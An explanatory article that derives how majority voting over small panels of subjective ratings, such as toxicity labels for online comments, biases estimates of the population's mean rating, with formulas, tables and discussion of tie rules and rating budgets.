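# How majority voting over subjective ratings biases estimates of the population mean

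## Subjective ratings, majority votes and the population mean

Majority voting is the standard way to turn several people's ratings of one item into a single label. If three people rate whether an online comment is toxic, and two say no and one says yes, the majority label is "not toxic" and the yes vote is lost. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the label is 0, while the average of the three ratings is 1/3. The population mean is the share of the whole population that would call the comment toxic. Nobody has measured it, and three ratings provide very little information about it.

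Developers use labels like this in bulk to train and test software that filters comments. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 research papers from 2020 to 2025, calls majority voting the standard practice for resolving disagreement between raters. Most researchers use only one to five raters per item, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026). Three is still normal. For example, three fluent speakers annotated each comment in *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of toxic comments.

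A label of 0 is an odd estimate of average opinion for a comment that a third of the panel objected to. We need to define some terms before we can determine whether it is wrong, and by how much.

### Items, raters and labels

The comment is the **item**, though an item could also be an image or a chatbot's reply. The three people are **raters**, and their number is the **panel size**, k, here 3. Each rater gives a **subjective label**, one on which informed, attentive people can differ without any of them being wrong. Disagreement caused by misreading the comment doesn't count, because the rater who misread it made a mistake. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about "ground truth", the single correct label that annotation projects usually assume. No such label exists when reasonable people who fully understand the task hold different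 opinions.

The **majority-vote label** is the answer that most of the panel gave, and a **minority rating** is any rating that differs from it, in this case the yes. A minority rating can still match the majority opinion in the population, as the yes does if 60% of the population would call the comment toxic. The term also doesn't imply that the rater belongs to a social minority, though they may.

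An even number of raters can split equally, so majority voting needs a rule for ties. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of song segments, four annotators rated each of 158 shared segments. The majority's answer became the label, and a 2–2 split counted as toxic because this was considered the more conservative outcome. This rule pushes the labels toward toxic, separately from any bias caused by majority voting itself. The dataset keeps the full annotation records, so later users can undo the choice. Using an odd number of raters with yes/no answers avoids ties.

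A **hard label** records one answer, while a **soft label** records the share of raters who chose each answer, which for the comment is 2/3 no and 1/3 yes. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, defined its soft labels this way. Soft labels also exist for the roughly 1.8 million comments in the Civil Comments data, from which *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) takes its toxicity examples. Up to ten raters marked each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", and the published score is the share who chose "very toxic" or "toxic".

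A soft label still describes only the panel, but it can be used to estimate the **population mean**, p, which is the average rating the item would get if everyone in the population of interest rated it. For yes/no labels, p is the share who would say yes. Anyone estimating p has to decide which population they mean, because p can differ a good deal between, say, the readers of one news site and the adults of a country.

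Finally, the **modal response** is the answer that the largest share of the population gives. With two possible answers, it is the one that more than half of people give. With more possible answers, the largest share can be fairly small. Suppose that 40% of people would mark a comment "not toxic", 25% "hard to say", 20% "toxic" and 15% "very toxic". The modal response is "not toxic", even though 60% of the population would choose something else.

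### What the label is supposed to stand for

A researcher who writes 0 next to the comment might be estimating the population mean. The 0 might instead record only which side the majority is on, that is, whether p is above or below one half. Or it might record a fact that doesn't depend on what the raters think, such as whether the comment contains a word from a banned list.

The same 0 can be right for one of these purposes and very inaccurate for another. If 45% of the population would call the comment toxic, 0 is correct as the majority's view but 45 percentage points too low as an estimate of the population mean. The 45% is at best indirect evidence of whether the comment contains the banned word, which anyone can check by reading it.

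*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) covers how to score classifiers (programs that assign labels) when human raters disagree. It places radiology, where a tumour is either present or not, at the opposite end of a spectrum from jokes, where the answer depends on the rater. Many tasks fall in between. For example, 90% of raters might say that one forum post breaks the community's standards, and 60% might say so of another. If breaking the standards is a matter of degree that depends on what the community thinks, the first post breaks them more. If the rules have one correct reading and both posts break them, the violations are equal and the first is just easier to spot. The ratings are the same in both cases, so whether a dissenting vote is information about opinion or an error depends on what the analyst thinks the ratings measure. Majority voting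 is much easier to justify when dissenting votes are errors.

Resnick and colleagues suspect that people take majority votes over subjective labels because of an intuition that one person's label may not reflect what most people think, and that the majority of several people is more likely to. This intuition is reasonable, but it only concerns which side most people are on. Getting from there to the population mean takes a further argument, which is easy to miss because people often call both "the consensus".

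*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) takes the population mean as the target for subjective concepts such as toxicity, and cites American obscenity law in support. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court made the judge of obscenity a hypothetical "average person" who applies the community standards of the day. On this view, the crowd's average judgement defines the answer rather than estimating a hidden one. Narimanzadeh and colleagues add the condition that opinion should cluster around a single peak. If half the population rates a comment 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half rates it 10, the mean of 5.5 describes nobody's opinion. Yes/no labels avoid this problem because their mean, p, is a share and fully describes how the population splits.

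### Bias and sampling error

Suppose p is 0.45, and a researcher repeatedly draws random panels of three from the population to rate the same comment. Each panel's average will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no single panel can give 0.45, but over many panels the averages centre on 0.45.

That scatter is **sampling error**, the random difference between an estimate and its expected value, which is the average over all the panels one might have drawn. It arises because only some people are asked. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* notes that a different sample could have produced a different estimate. Bigger samples generally shrink the error, and a census has none because it asks everyone.

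Panels of three raters vary a lot by chance. The probability of exactly two noes and one yes is 3p(1 − p)², which is 38% if p is 0.2, 41% if p is 0.45 and 29% if p is 0.6. So the panel in the example would be unremarkable if one person in five in the population found the comment toxic, and not very surprising if most people did.

Bias is the part of the error that repeated sampling does not cancel. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, define it as a systematic distortion, in contrast to random error, which balances out on average. The version that matters for voting is **aggregation bias**, the difference between the expected value of the aggregated label and the population mean:

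aggregation bias = E[aggregated label] − p

The plain average of randomly drawn ratings has zero bias at any panel size, even k = 1. A single rating is always 0 or 1, so it almost never equals p, but its errors above and below p cancel out on average. An estimator (a rule for turning ratings into an estimate) can be unbiased but very noisy, or biased but very stable.

Aggregation bias therefore cannot be measured from one panel. The vote on this comment replaces 1/3 with 0, but the difference is not the bias, because 1/3 is only the panel's average and the population mean p is unknown. Dropping the yes makes the estimate much worse if p is 0.45, but improves it if p is 0.1, since 0 then misses by 0.1 and 1/3 misses by 0.23. The vote's 0 is closer than 1/3 whenever p is below 1/6. Any claim that voting distorts the mean has to be about the average over many panels.

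All of this assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population of interest, but often they are not. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young compared with the US population. If such a pool is used to represent the general public, the average of all ratings will also be a biased estimate of p. Changing how the ratings are combined does not fix this bias, because it comes from how the raters were recruited.

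"Bias" can also mean prejudice against a person or group. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish this societal sense from the statistical one and criticise recent research, including work by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, for conflating the two. A rater whose answer is far from the group's average deviates in the statistical sense but is not necessarily prejudiced. The one person who said yes to the comment may belong to the community it targets and recognise an insult that the other two missed, in which case the average reflects the other two raters' prejudice, or at least their ignorance.

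Aggregation bias is a property of a procedure and is measured against p, whether or not the population's opinion is fair. If most people judge comments more harshly when the author is Black, that prejudice is part of p, and a statistically unbiased estimate will reproduce it.

### The claim about majority voting

Narimanzadeh and colleagues argue that the ratings a majority vote discards always come from "minority raters holding less popular opinions", rather than from a random selection of raters. The vote can discard between a third and a half of the ratings. Because panels are small, the estimated mean is already likely to have a high error, and discarding these ratings moves it further from the true population mean. Taken to the extreme, majority voting amounts to running a survey and then describing the population by its most common response.

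The "third to a half" can be reconstructed for yes/no labels and an odd number of raters, k. A majority vote then discards at most (k − 1)/2 of the k ratings, which is one of three, two of five, three of seven, and so on towards one half. It discards none when the raters are unanimous.

The argument is in words, without a derivation, and the simulation in the same paper is about something else, a comparison of voting with a method in which raters judge items in pairs. There is also a small mismatch to clear up. The mean that Narimanzadeh and colleagues have in mind is the average *strength* of toxicity that people perceive, on a continuous scale, whereas a vote works on yes/no answers. Their model connects the two, because a rater says yes when the perceived strength exceeds a personal threshold. If strengths and thresholds both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and are independent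 of each other, then

p = Φ((μ − t) / √(σ² + τ²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of perceived strength, t and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the thresholds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the centre of the bell curve into a share of the population. A higher mean strength gives a higher p, but two comments with different mean strengths can both have p = 1/3 if people disagree more about one of them. A majority-vote label can be compared directly with the yes share, p, so p is the natural quantity for testing the claim.

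Fleisig and colleagues later repeat the claim almost word for word in a list of obstacles to capturing a population's opinion, and connect it to models whose confidence does not match the spread of human views. They cite Narimanzadeh and colleagues for it and add no derivation, so the two papers do not count as independent support. They also use "averaging" for both majority voting and the averaging of scale ratings, which can mislead readers because averaging the comment's ratings keeps the minority "yes" that a majority vote discards.

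The claim combines several statements that could be true or false separately. Discarded ratings are by definition less popular within their panel, but whether they are less popular in the population is a question of probability. Algebra can show whether discarding them moves the expected label away from p, and whether it does so for every value of p. The third-to-a-half figure measures how many ratings are discarded, not how far the estimate moves. The remark about small panels mixes sampling error with bias, and adding raters may affect the two differently. The comparison with a survey that reports only its modal response uses the phrase "taken to the extreme" without specifying what becomes extreme, though the obvious candidate is the number of raters.

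## How a majority vote shifts the estimate

If 45% of the population would call a comment toxic, the majority-vote labels of random panels of three average only 0.425. The vote understates the toxic share by about 2.5 percentage points here. For a comment with p = 0.2 it understates it by almost 10, and for one with p = 0.6 it overstates it by 5. (Worked numbers without a named source, here and below, are calculations made for this reference.)

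### One item, three raters

Assume that each rater is drawn at random from the population and answers without seeing the other ratings. Each rating is then a yes with probability p, independently of the rest, even if the raters differ from one another. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025), a paper on training language models to predict how human preferences divide, models each person as having their own probability of saying yes. One person might always say yes while another wavers. The average of these probabilities over the population is p, so a randomly chosen rater says yes with probability p.

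A panel of three votes yes if all three raters say yes, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because any of the three could be the dissenter. The label is 1 in these cases and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is

E[label] = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Subtracting p gives the aggregation bias:

bias = 3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The first two factors are positive unless the whole population agrees, so the sign of the bias depends on 2p − 1. The vote makes yes look rarer than it is if less than half the population would say yes, and more common than it is if more than half would. The bias is zero when p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

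| Population mean, p | Expected three-vote label | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | −0.043 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | −0.072 |
| 0.20 | 0.104 | −0.096 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | −0.084 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | −0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | +0.048 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | +0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | +0.072 |

*Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (Galam, 2017) also uses most of these labels. It applies methods from physics to a different problem, in which a small random group of citizens chooses a president. The formula is the same because the probability that the president comes from party A is the probability that most of the group supports A.

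The bias is largest where its slope, 6p − 6p² − 1, is zero, which is at p = 0.5 ± 1/(2√3), or about 0.21 and 0.79. Its absolute value there is about 0.096, so the expected label of a three-person panel is never more than 10 percentage points from the population mean. The bias can still be large relative to the mean when an opinion is rare. If one person in twenty objects to a comment, the absolute bias is only about 4 percentage points, but a majority objects in about one panel in 138.

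### Where the bias comes from

The plain average of the ratings is unbiased because each rating has expected value p, so their average does too. Li and colleagues prove that the variance of this average is p(1 − p)/k for k ratings. A majority vote rounds the panel's average to 0 or 1, and the rounding introduces the bias.

With three raters, a majority vote lowers a panel's average from 1/3 to 0 if there is one yes, and raises it from 2/3 to 1 if there are two. Unanimous panels keep their averages. The two changes are the same size, so they would cancel if both kinds of split panel were equally common, but they usually aren't. With p at 0.45, 40.8% of panels have one yes and 33.4% have two. Each change is 1/3, so the 7.4-point difference produces the 2.5-point downward bias.

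A majority vote sometimes discards the more popular rating in the population, although Narimanzadeh and colleagues argue that the discarded ratings are always the less popular ones. A panel of three discards a yes with probability 3p(1 − p)² and a no with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the share of yeses among the discarded ratings is 1 − p. If 45% of the population would answer yes (p = 0.45), 55% of the discarded ratings are yeses and 45% are noes, even though no is the more popular answer.

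They are right about the more important point, that the discarding isn't random. A rating picked at random is a yes with probability p, while a discarded rating is a yes with probability 1 − p. If the researcher instead discarded one rating from each panel at random, the average of the remaining two would still be unbiased. The discarded share is also smaller than their range of a third to a half suggests, because many panels are unanimous. Averaged over all panels of three, it is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter.

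The size of the bias depends on whether the ratings within a panel are independent. Suppose that 30% of the population belongs to a group in which 90% would call a comment toxic, and that only 10% of everyone else would. The population mean is 0.34. If panels of three are drawn at random from the whole population, the expected majority label is 0.268. If each panel is drawn from only one of the two groups, chosen in proportion to its size, the expected label is 0.311. The bias is smaller in the second case because like-minded panels split less often, so the vote discards fewer minority ratings. The expected average rating is 0.34 in both cases.

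### Any odd panel

For an odd panel of k raters, the expected label is the binomial probability of more than k/2 yeses:

E[label] = Σ C(k, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = (k + 1)/2 to m = k

Here C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m raters out of k. The bias always has the same sign as it does for three raters. This isn't obvious from the sum, but a formula in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) shows it by adding raters two at a time.

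Two new raters can only change the result if the existing panel is split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. They may turn a narrow no into a yes or a narrow yes into a no. The difference between the probabilities of these two events is the change in the expected label:

E[label, k + 2 raters] − E[label, k raters] = (2p − 1) · C(k, (k + 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᐟ²

When k = 1, the label is one person's rating, and its expected value is the population mean, p. Adding two raters changes the expected value by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is therefore the bias of a three-person panel. Each further pair of raters adds a term with the same sign. The bias of any odd panel of three or more is therefore zero only when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. At every other value of p, it pushes the estimate away from 0.5, and it grows as raters are added.

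Resnick and colleagues had already used an item with p = 0.6 to show that majority panels can be biased. They attribute the bias to the vote over-representing the most frequent label. Grossi's formula extends the result to all values of p.

Grossi uses the formula to prove Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns questions with a right answer. In the theorem, p is the probability that a voter gets the answer right, and if p is above one half, larger juries are right more often. With subjective ratings, the expected majority label moves away from p in the same way, but the shift is a bias because p is the quantity to estimate.

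### The average of a whole dataset

Researchers who want to know what share of a site's comments people find toxic may report the share that majority vote labels toxic. The bias of this figure is the average of the biases for the individual comments, even if the same raters label many comments, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent.

A concrete dataset helps. Let p vary from comment to comment according to a Beta(1,3) distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 that is highest at 0 and falls steadily. Most comments then bother few people, and one in eight has a p above 0.5. The mean of p is 0.25. If panels of three rate 10,000 such comments, the expected results are:

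| Yes ratings on the panel | Comments | Majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | not toxic |
| 1 | 3,000 | not toxic |
| 2 | 1,500 | toxic |
| 3 | 500 | toxic |

The raters answered yes in 7,500 of 30,000 ratings, or 25%. A majority vote labels 2,000 of the 10,000 comments toxic, or 20%. The vote gives a lower estimate because it overrides 3,000 yeses and only 1,500 noes. With five raters per comment instead of three, the share labeled toxic falls to 17.9%. As the number of raters per comment grows, this share approaches 12.5%, the share of comments that most people would call toxic.

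Collecting more comments doesn't remove the bias. The standard error of the voted share (the typical size of its sampling error) falls from 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 comments to 0.04 points with a million, but the estimate still converges to 20% instead of the correct 25%.

How to correct a voted share depends on how p is spread across the items. If every comment in a dataset has a p of exactly 0.25, the mean is still 25%, but the three-vote share is 15.6%. If instead a quarter of the comments strike everyone as toxic and the rest strike nobody as toxic, the voted share is 25% and there is no bias. A voted share of 20% is therefore compatible with a true mean of 20%, of 25%, or of 29% if all the comments are equally contested, and the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

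Item biases can also have opposite signs and partly cancel. Resnick and colleagues construct a dataset in which 35% of items have a p of 0.9 and the other 65% have a p of 0.3. The vote raises the first group to 0.972 and lowers the second to 0.216. The second group is larger, so the overall mean drops from 0.51 to 0.481. Most of the voted labels are therefore negative, even though most of the individual ratings are positive. They use the example to show that voting can put two classifiers in the wrong order, but the same problem affects anyone reporting which answer was more common.

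The biases cancel completely when the distribution of p is symmetric about 0.5, because the bias at 1 − p is equal and opposite to the bias at p. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the dataset's mean and the expected voted share are both 0.5. The individual items are still biased, by an average of 6 percentage points in absolute value.

This matters when someone divides the dataset. Suppose p follows a Beta(1,3) distribution in one forum and its mirror image, Beta(3,1), in another. The true means are 25% and 75%, but majority voting gives 20% and 80%. These errors cancel when the forums are pooled with equal numbers of comments, but a comparison between the forums shows a gap of 60 points instead of the true 50.

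Voting widens the gap between two items when their values of p are near 0.5 and narrows it when they are near 0 or 1. It multiplies a small difference in p by 6p(1 − p), which is above 1 when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 and peaks at 1.5 when p is 0.5. Two comments at 0.45 and 0.55 have expected labels of 0.425 and 0.575, so a gap of 10 points becomes 15. Two comments at 0.05 and 0.10 have expected labels of 0.007 and 0.028, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 2.

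Narimanzadeh and colleagues suspect that majority voting inflates prejudice already present in the ratings, though they note in a footnote that it might sometimes reduce it. Suppose a profile photo showing a Black author makes people more likely to call the same text toxic. Voting magnifies the difference if the photo raises p from 0.45 to 0.55, but shrinks it by more than half if the photo raises p from 0.05 to 0.10. In their simulations, voted labels generally showed more of the raters' prejudice than labels from pairwise comparisons did. This fits the first case, though pairwise comparison is a different method from averaging yes/no ratings.

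### Ties and other voting rules

With an even panel, the expected label depends on how ties are handled. Galam's 2017 paper proves that if a fair coin breaks ties, an even panel gives the same expected label as a panel with one fewer rater.

If a coin flip breaks ties, adding a fourth rater to a panel of three doesn't change the probability that the panel's label is yes. The fourth rating matters only when it creates a tie. If each rater says yes with probability p, a 2–1 yes becomes a tie with probability 3p²(1 − p)², and the coin turns half of these ties into noes. A 1–2 no becomes a tie with the same probability, and the coin turns half of these into yeses, so the two effects cancel. Since a yes/no label is fully described by its probability of being yes, the researcher pays for a fourth rating but gets a label statistically identical to that of a three-person panel.

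By the same rule, two raters with a coin flip to break ties are equivalent to one rater, and the label is unbiased. Replacing the coin with a randomly chosen third rater introduces bias, because that person is more likely than a coin to side with the population's majority. The expected label becomes p² + 2p(1 − p) · p, or 3p² − 2p³, the same as if all three had voted from the start.

The tie-breaker often isn't a random member of the population either. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority rule and 27 that bring in annotators from outside the original pool. If an outside expert settles disagreements between two raters and says yes with probability e, the bias is p(1 − p)(2e − 1). An expert who is strict about toxicity raises the estimate even for comments that most people would accept.

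A fixed rule is like an expert who always gives the same answer. Here is what it does to panels of four, with the coin for comparison:

| p | Coin decides | Ties count as yes | Ties count as no | Tied items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.181 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.348 | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.916 | 0.652 | 0.886 |
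| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.996 |

In groups of four, the point where the bias changes sign moves from 0.5 to about 0.23 if ties count as yes, and to 0.77 if they count as no. These values come from *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2025), which models people who repeatedly discuss a question in groups of four and adopt the local majority's view, with shared prejudice settling ties. In that model, an opinion favoured by the prejudice can eventually take over the whole population if it starts with more than 23% support. Labelling has only one round, so the shift is smaller, but a comment with p = 0.3 still gets an expected label that is too high when ties count as yes.

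*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* labels a segment toxic when its annotators tie. This must have little effect on the overall toxicity rate, because only 158 segments have four annotations and the other 2,238 have one. If the annotators were random draws from the population, the single annotations would be unbiased, and a bias of at most 22 points on the 158 segments would shift the overall rate by at most 1.5 points.

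The finer categories are more susceptible to this bias than the overall toxicity label. Only the annotators who found a segment toxic vote on its categories, and ties again count as positive. After a 2–2 split on toxicity, only two annotators vote on the categories, so a segment can be assigned a category that just one of the four marked.

Dropping tied items treats yes and no alike for a single item, but it exaggerates the majority more than the coin does, as the table shows, because only panels with a clear winner remain. It also changes which items are in the dataset. In the Beta(1,3) example with four raters, about 17% of comments would end in a tie, and their mean p is 0.375, compared with 0.25 overall. Removing them lowers the true mean of the remaining comments to 0.224, and the vote then lowers the estimate to 0.138. Counting ties as toxic would give an estimate of 0.286, which is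 closer to the truth than the coin's 0.20, but only because two errors happen to offset each other in this dataset.

When raters choose among more than two answers, another kind of tie is possible. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) sorts posts into neutral, abusive and hateful. Two neutral votes, two abusive and one hateful would tie neutral with abusive, although three of the five raters found the post problematic. The study therefore decides first whether a post is problematic, and then whether it is abusive or hateful. It compares rules that lean towards the more or less hateful answer at each stage, and keeps the one whose results best match the existing labels of an older dataset. This is a sensible way to stay consistent with that dataset, but it shows which rule comes closest to average opinion only if the older labels were themselves good estimates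 of it.

Researchers can choose a threshold other than half the panel. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020), which introduces the ToLD-Br dataset of tweets with three annotators each, discusses three options. If all three annotators must agree, a model learns to flag only evident offence. Accepting a single annotator's objection respects differences of opinion, but is risky if the system will delete tweets. The majority rule is in between. For a tweet with a p of 0.25, the expected labels are 0.016 if all three must agree, 0.156 if two must and 0.578 if one is enough.

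None of these is close to 0.25, but their average is exactly 0.25. The number of rules that label a tweet as toxic equals the number of yes ratings it received, so adding up the toxic labels from all three rules gives the total number of yes ratings. The dataset's creators report how many tweets each rule labels as toxic, so anyone can calculate the plain average rating without the individual answers by adding those counts and dividing by three times the number of tweets.

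### The shift on a scale of toxicity

So far we have been estimating a share of people. Narimanzadeh and colleagues make a claim about the average perceived strength of toxicity, which we can check with their threshold model. In their baseline simulation, perceptions of a comment and personal thresholds each have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The average threshold is 0.

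If a comment has an average perceived strength of 0.5, the share of people who would call it toxic is Φ(0.5/0.71), or 0.76. With majority votes from panels of three, the expected label rises to 0.855. An analyst who took 0.855 for the share of the population would infer a strength of about 0.75, which is 50% above the actual 0.5. Each panel gives only a 0 or a 1, so the 0.855 would have to be an average over many panels, or over many comments of the same strength.

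The factor of about one and a half holds over most of the scale. A true strength of 0.1 becomes 0.15, and a true strength of 1 becomes 1.49. Measured in shares, the bias is smaller for the comment at strength 1 than for the one at 0.5 (6 percentage points against 9.5), because nearly everyone already says yes and the share can't rise much further. Measured in strength, the bias is about twice as large for the comment at strength 1, because near the top a small change in the share corresponds to a large change in strength. Whether voting distorts moderate or extreme comments more therefore depends on which scale the researcher reports.

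For a single comment, the claim is right in expectation unless the comment's average strength equals the average threshold. A majority vote lowers the expected yes share for comments below the threshold and raises it for those above. These shifts cancel in the same paper's simulated dataset because its comments have strengths spread evenly on both sides of 0. Three-person panels would label half of those comments toxic on average, which is the correct share, so the overall estimate has no bias.

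## What the number of raters per item changes

Narimanzadeh and colleagues argue that small panels already make the estimated mean inaccurate and that voting makes it worse. Adding raters usually brings a single comment's label closer to the population mean. But the bias grows with each added pair of raters, and in a sizable dataset it soon makes up most of the error.

### Bias and total error

The standard measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the estimate and the true value, averaged over all the panels a researcher might draw. It has two components:

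mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the part due to sampling error. For a comment that 30% of the population would call toxic, the figures are:

| Raters, k | Expected majority label | Bias | Variance of the label | Squared error of the vote | Squared error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.216 | −0.084 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
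| 5 | 0.163 | −0.137 | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.042 |
| 9 | 0.099 | −0.201 | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.023 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.300 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |

At p = 0.3, larger panels are more likely to vote no, which reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. The total squared error therefore shrinks, but never below 0.09 (0.3²). For any p, this floor is the square of the minority's share. The plain average has no such floor. At p = 0.3, the average of just three ratings has a lower squared error (0.07) than a majority vote of the entire population (0.09).

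So the claim holds for total error but not for bias. A small panel gives a large error on a comment like this one, and voting adds to it, but the bias is smaller on small panels and absent with a single rater. Voting adds about 0.11 to the squared error of the average whether there are three, five or nine raters, so it does no extra harm on small panels.

An evenly split population is the worst case. The label is always 0 or 1, so it differs from a p of 0.5 by exactly 0.5, however many people vote.

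At the other extreme, voting can reduce the total error. With three raters, the expected squared error is 4[p(1 − p)]² for the vote and p(1 − p)/3 for the average. The vote's error is lower if p is below about 0.09 or above about 0.91, because a lone dissenting rating then pulls the average too far. About a quarter of the comments in the Beta(1,3) dataset from the previous section are this uncontroversial. The vote reduces the expected error for each of them, but it biases all the low ones downward, and averaging across comments does not remove that bias.

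Averaging over many comments divides the variance by the number of comments but does not change the bias. Suppose every comment has a p of 0.3. With only three comments, panels of three give a lower total error for the voted share than panels of five. With six or more, a single rating per comment gives a lower error than either. With 1,000 comments, the voted share is typically off by 8.5 percentage points with panels of three and 13.7 points with panels of five, while single ratings are off by 1.4 points. Anyone who applied the claim about small panels to a dataset's average would get the effect of panel size backwards, unless the biases of different comments happened to cancel.

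### How many ratings a vote drops

The range of a third to a half that Narimanzadeh and colleagues give is a range of maximums, (k − 1)/(2k) for an odd panel. The expected share is lower, because most panels don't split so closely. If m of the k raters say yes, the vote drops the smaller of m and k − m ratings, so

expected dropped share = Σ [min(m, k − m)/k] · C(k, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 0 to m = k

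For three raters this is p(1 − p), as in the previous section, and for five it is p(1 − p) + [p(1 − p)]². As k grows, it rises towards the minority's share of the population, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

For the comment with p = 0.3, a majority vote discards an average of 21% of the ratings with three raters, 25% with five and 28% with nine. This share approaches 30% as the number of raters grows. If only 5% of people object to a comment, the average share discarded never exceeds 5%. Even when the population is evenly split, the average exceeds a third only with seven or more raters.

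The dropped share rises with k because unanimous panels become rarer. At p = 0.3, 37% of three-person panels agree completely, compared with 17% of five-person panels and 4% of nine-person panels. Small panels therefore miss much of the disagreement before any vote takes place. For a single comment, no method of combining the ratings can recover the opinions of people who weren't asked.

### When the panel's majority is not the population's

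A small panel often votes against the majority of the population. If 40% of people would call a comment toxic, 35% of three-person panels will label it toxic. In most of these cases (29% of all panels), two raters call the comment toxic and the vote discards the third rating. In the rest (6% of all panels), all three raters call it toxic.

These chance majorities become less common as panels grow, but slowly when opinion is close to even:

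| Population mean, p | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22% | 16% | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 35% | 32% | 27% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 31% | 16% |

Larger panels are therefore better for finding out which side most people are on. But these chance majorities reduce the bias in estimates of the population mean. Without them, the expected label for a comment with p = 0.4 would be 0 instead of 0.352, so the bias grows as larger panels make them rarer.

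In the example with 10,000 comments, panels of three labeled 2,000 comments toxic, but most of the population would not call about 1,160 of those toxic. Panels only occasionally label a mildly contested comment toxic by chance, but there are so many such comments that these errors outnumber the correct labels on the few comments that most people do object to. The labels therefore overstate the share of comments that most people would call toxic. At 20%, they still understate the average share of people who object to a comment, which is 25%.

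Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021) warned early on, in *The Problem of Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing with Binary Classes*, that three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, which can give researchers false confidence in their labels. In 3,000 crowdsourced labels for an online hate dataset, full agreement fell steadily from 28.4% with three raters to 19.5% with nine.

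Some fall in full agreement is unavoidable as raters are added, because an extra rater can break a unanimous verdict but can't create one. It is therefore odd that Salminen and colleagues report higher agreement with ten raters than with any other number. If that figure also measures full agreement, something other than panel size must explain it, such as different raters or comments. The fall from three raters to nine also doesn't fit panels in which the three are drawn from the nine. If nine raters agree on 19.5% of comments and split 5–4 on the rest, three of them picked at random would still agree on about 33%, not 28.4%. The figures are good evidence that raters often disagree about online hate, but a poor guide to how quickly agreement falls as panels grow.

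Even with ten raters, 4.11% of the votes were ties. Salminen and colleagues conclude that more raters help but don't solve the problem, and suggest having five or more people label a small sample to see whether agreement is stable. This check requires few extra labels and would reveal many of the contested comments that look settled with only three raters.

### Splitting a budget between items and raters

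Most researchers can afford a certain number of ratings and have to decide how to spread them. Suppose N items are a random sample from a large collection and k new raters rate each one. The plain average of all Nk ratings is unbiased for the collection's mean, and its variance is

variance = V/N + W/(Nk)

V is the variance of p across items, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much people disagree about a typical item. The budget fixes Nk, and so fixes the second term, W/(Nk). The first term, V/N, shrinks as N grows, so to estimate a dataset mean it is best to collect one rating each on as many items as possible. The estimated mean of a single item has variance p(1 − p)/k, which shrinks only when more raters see that item.

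Here is what 3,000 ratings buy if p follows the Beta(1,3) distribution:

| Raters per comment | Comments | Typical error of the dataset mean | Typical error of one comment's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.8 points | 39 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 300 | 1.3 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3.6 points | 4 points |

Going from one rater per item to three makes the estimate of the dataset mean only slightly less accurate, and it shows where people disagree. Taking a majority vote of the three ratings reduces accuracy much more, raising the typical error from 0.9 to about 5 points, nearly all of it bias.

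Estimating an item's mean accurately requires many raters. If people are evenly split on whether a comment is toxic, estimating that split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 raters. If 10% of people find the comment toxic, the same precision takes about 35.

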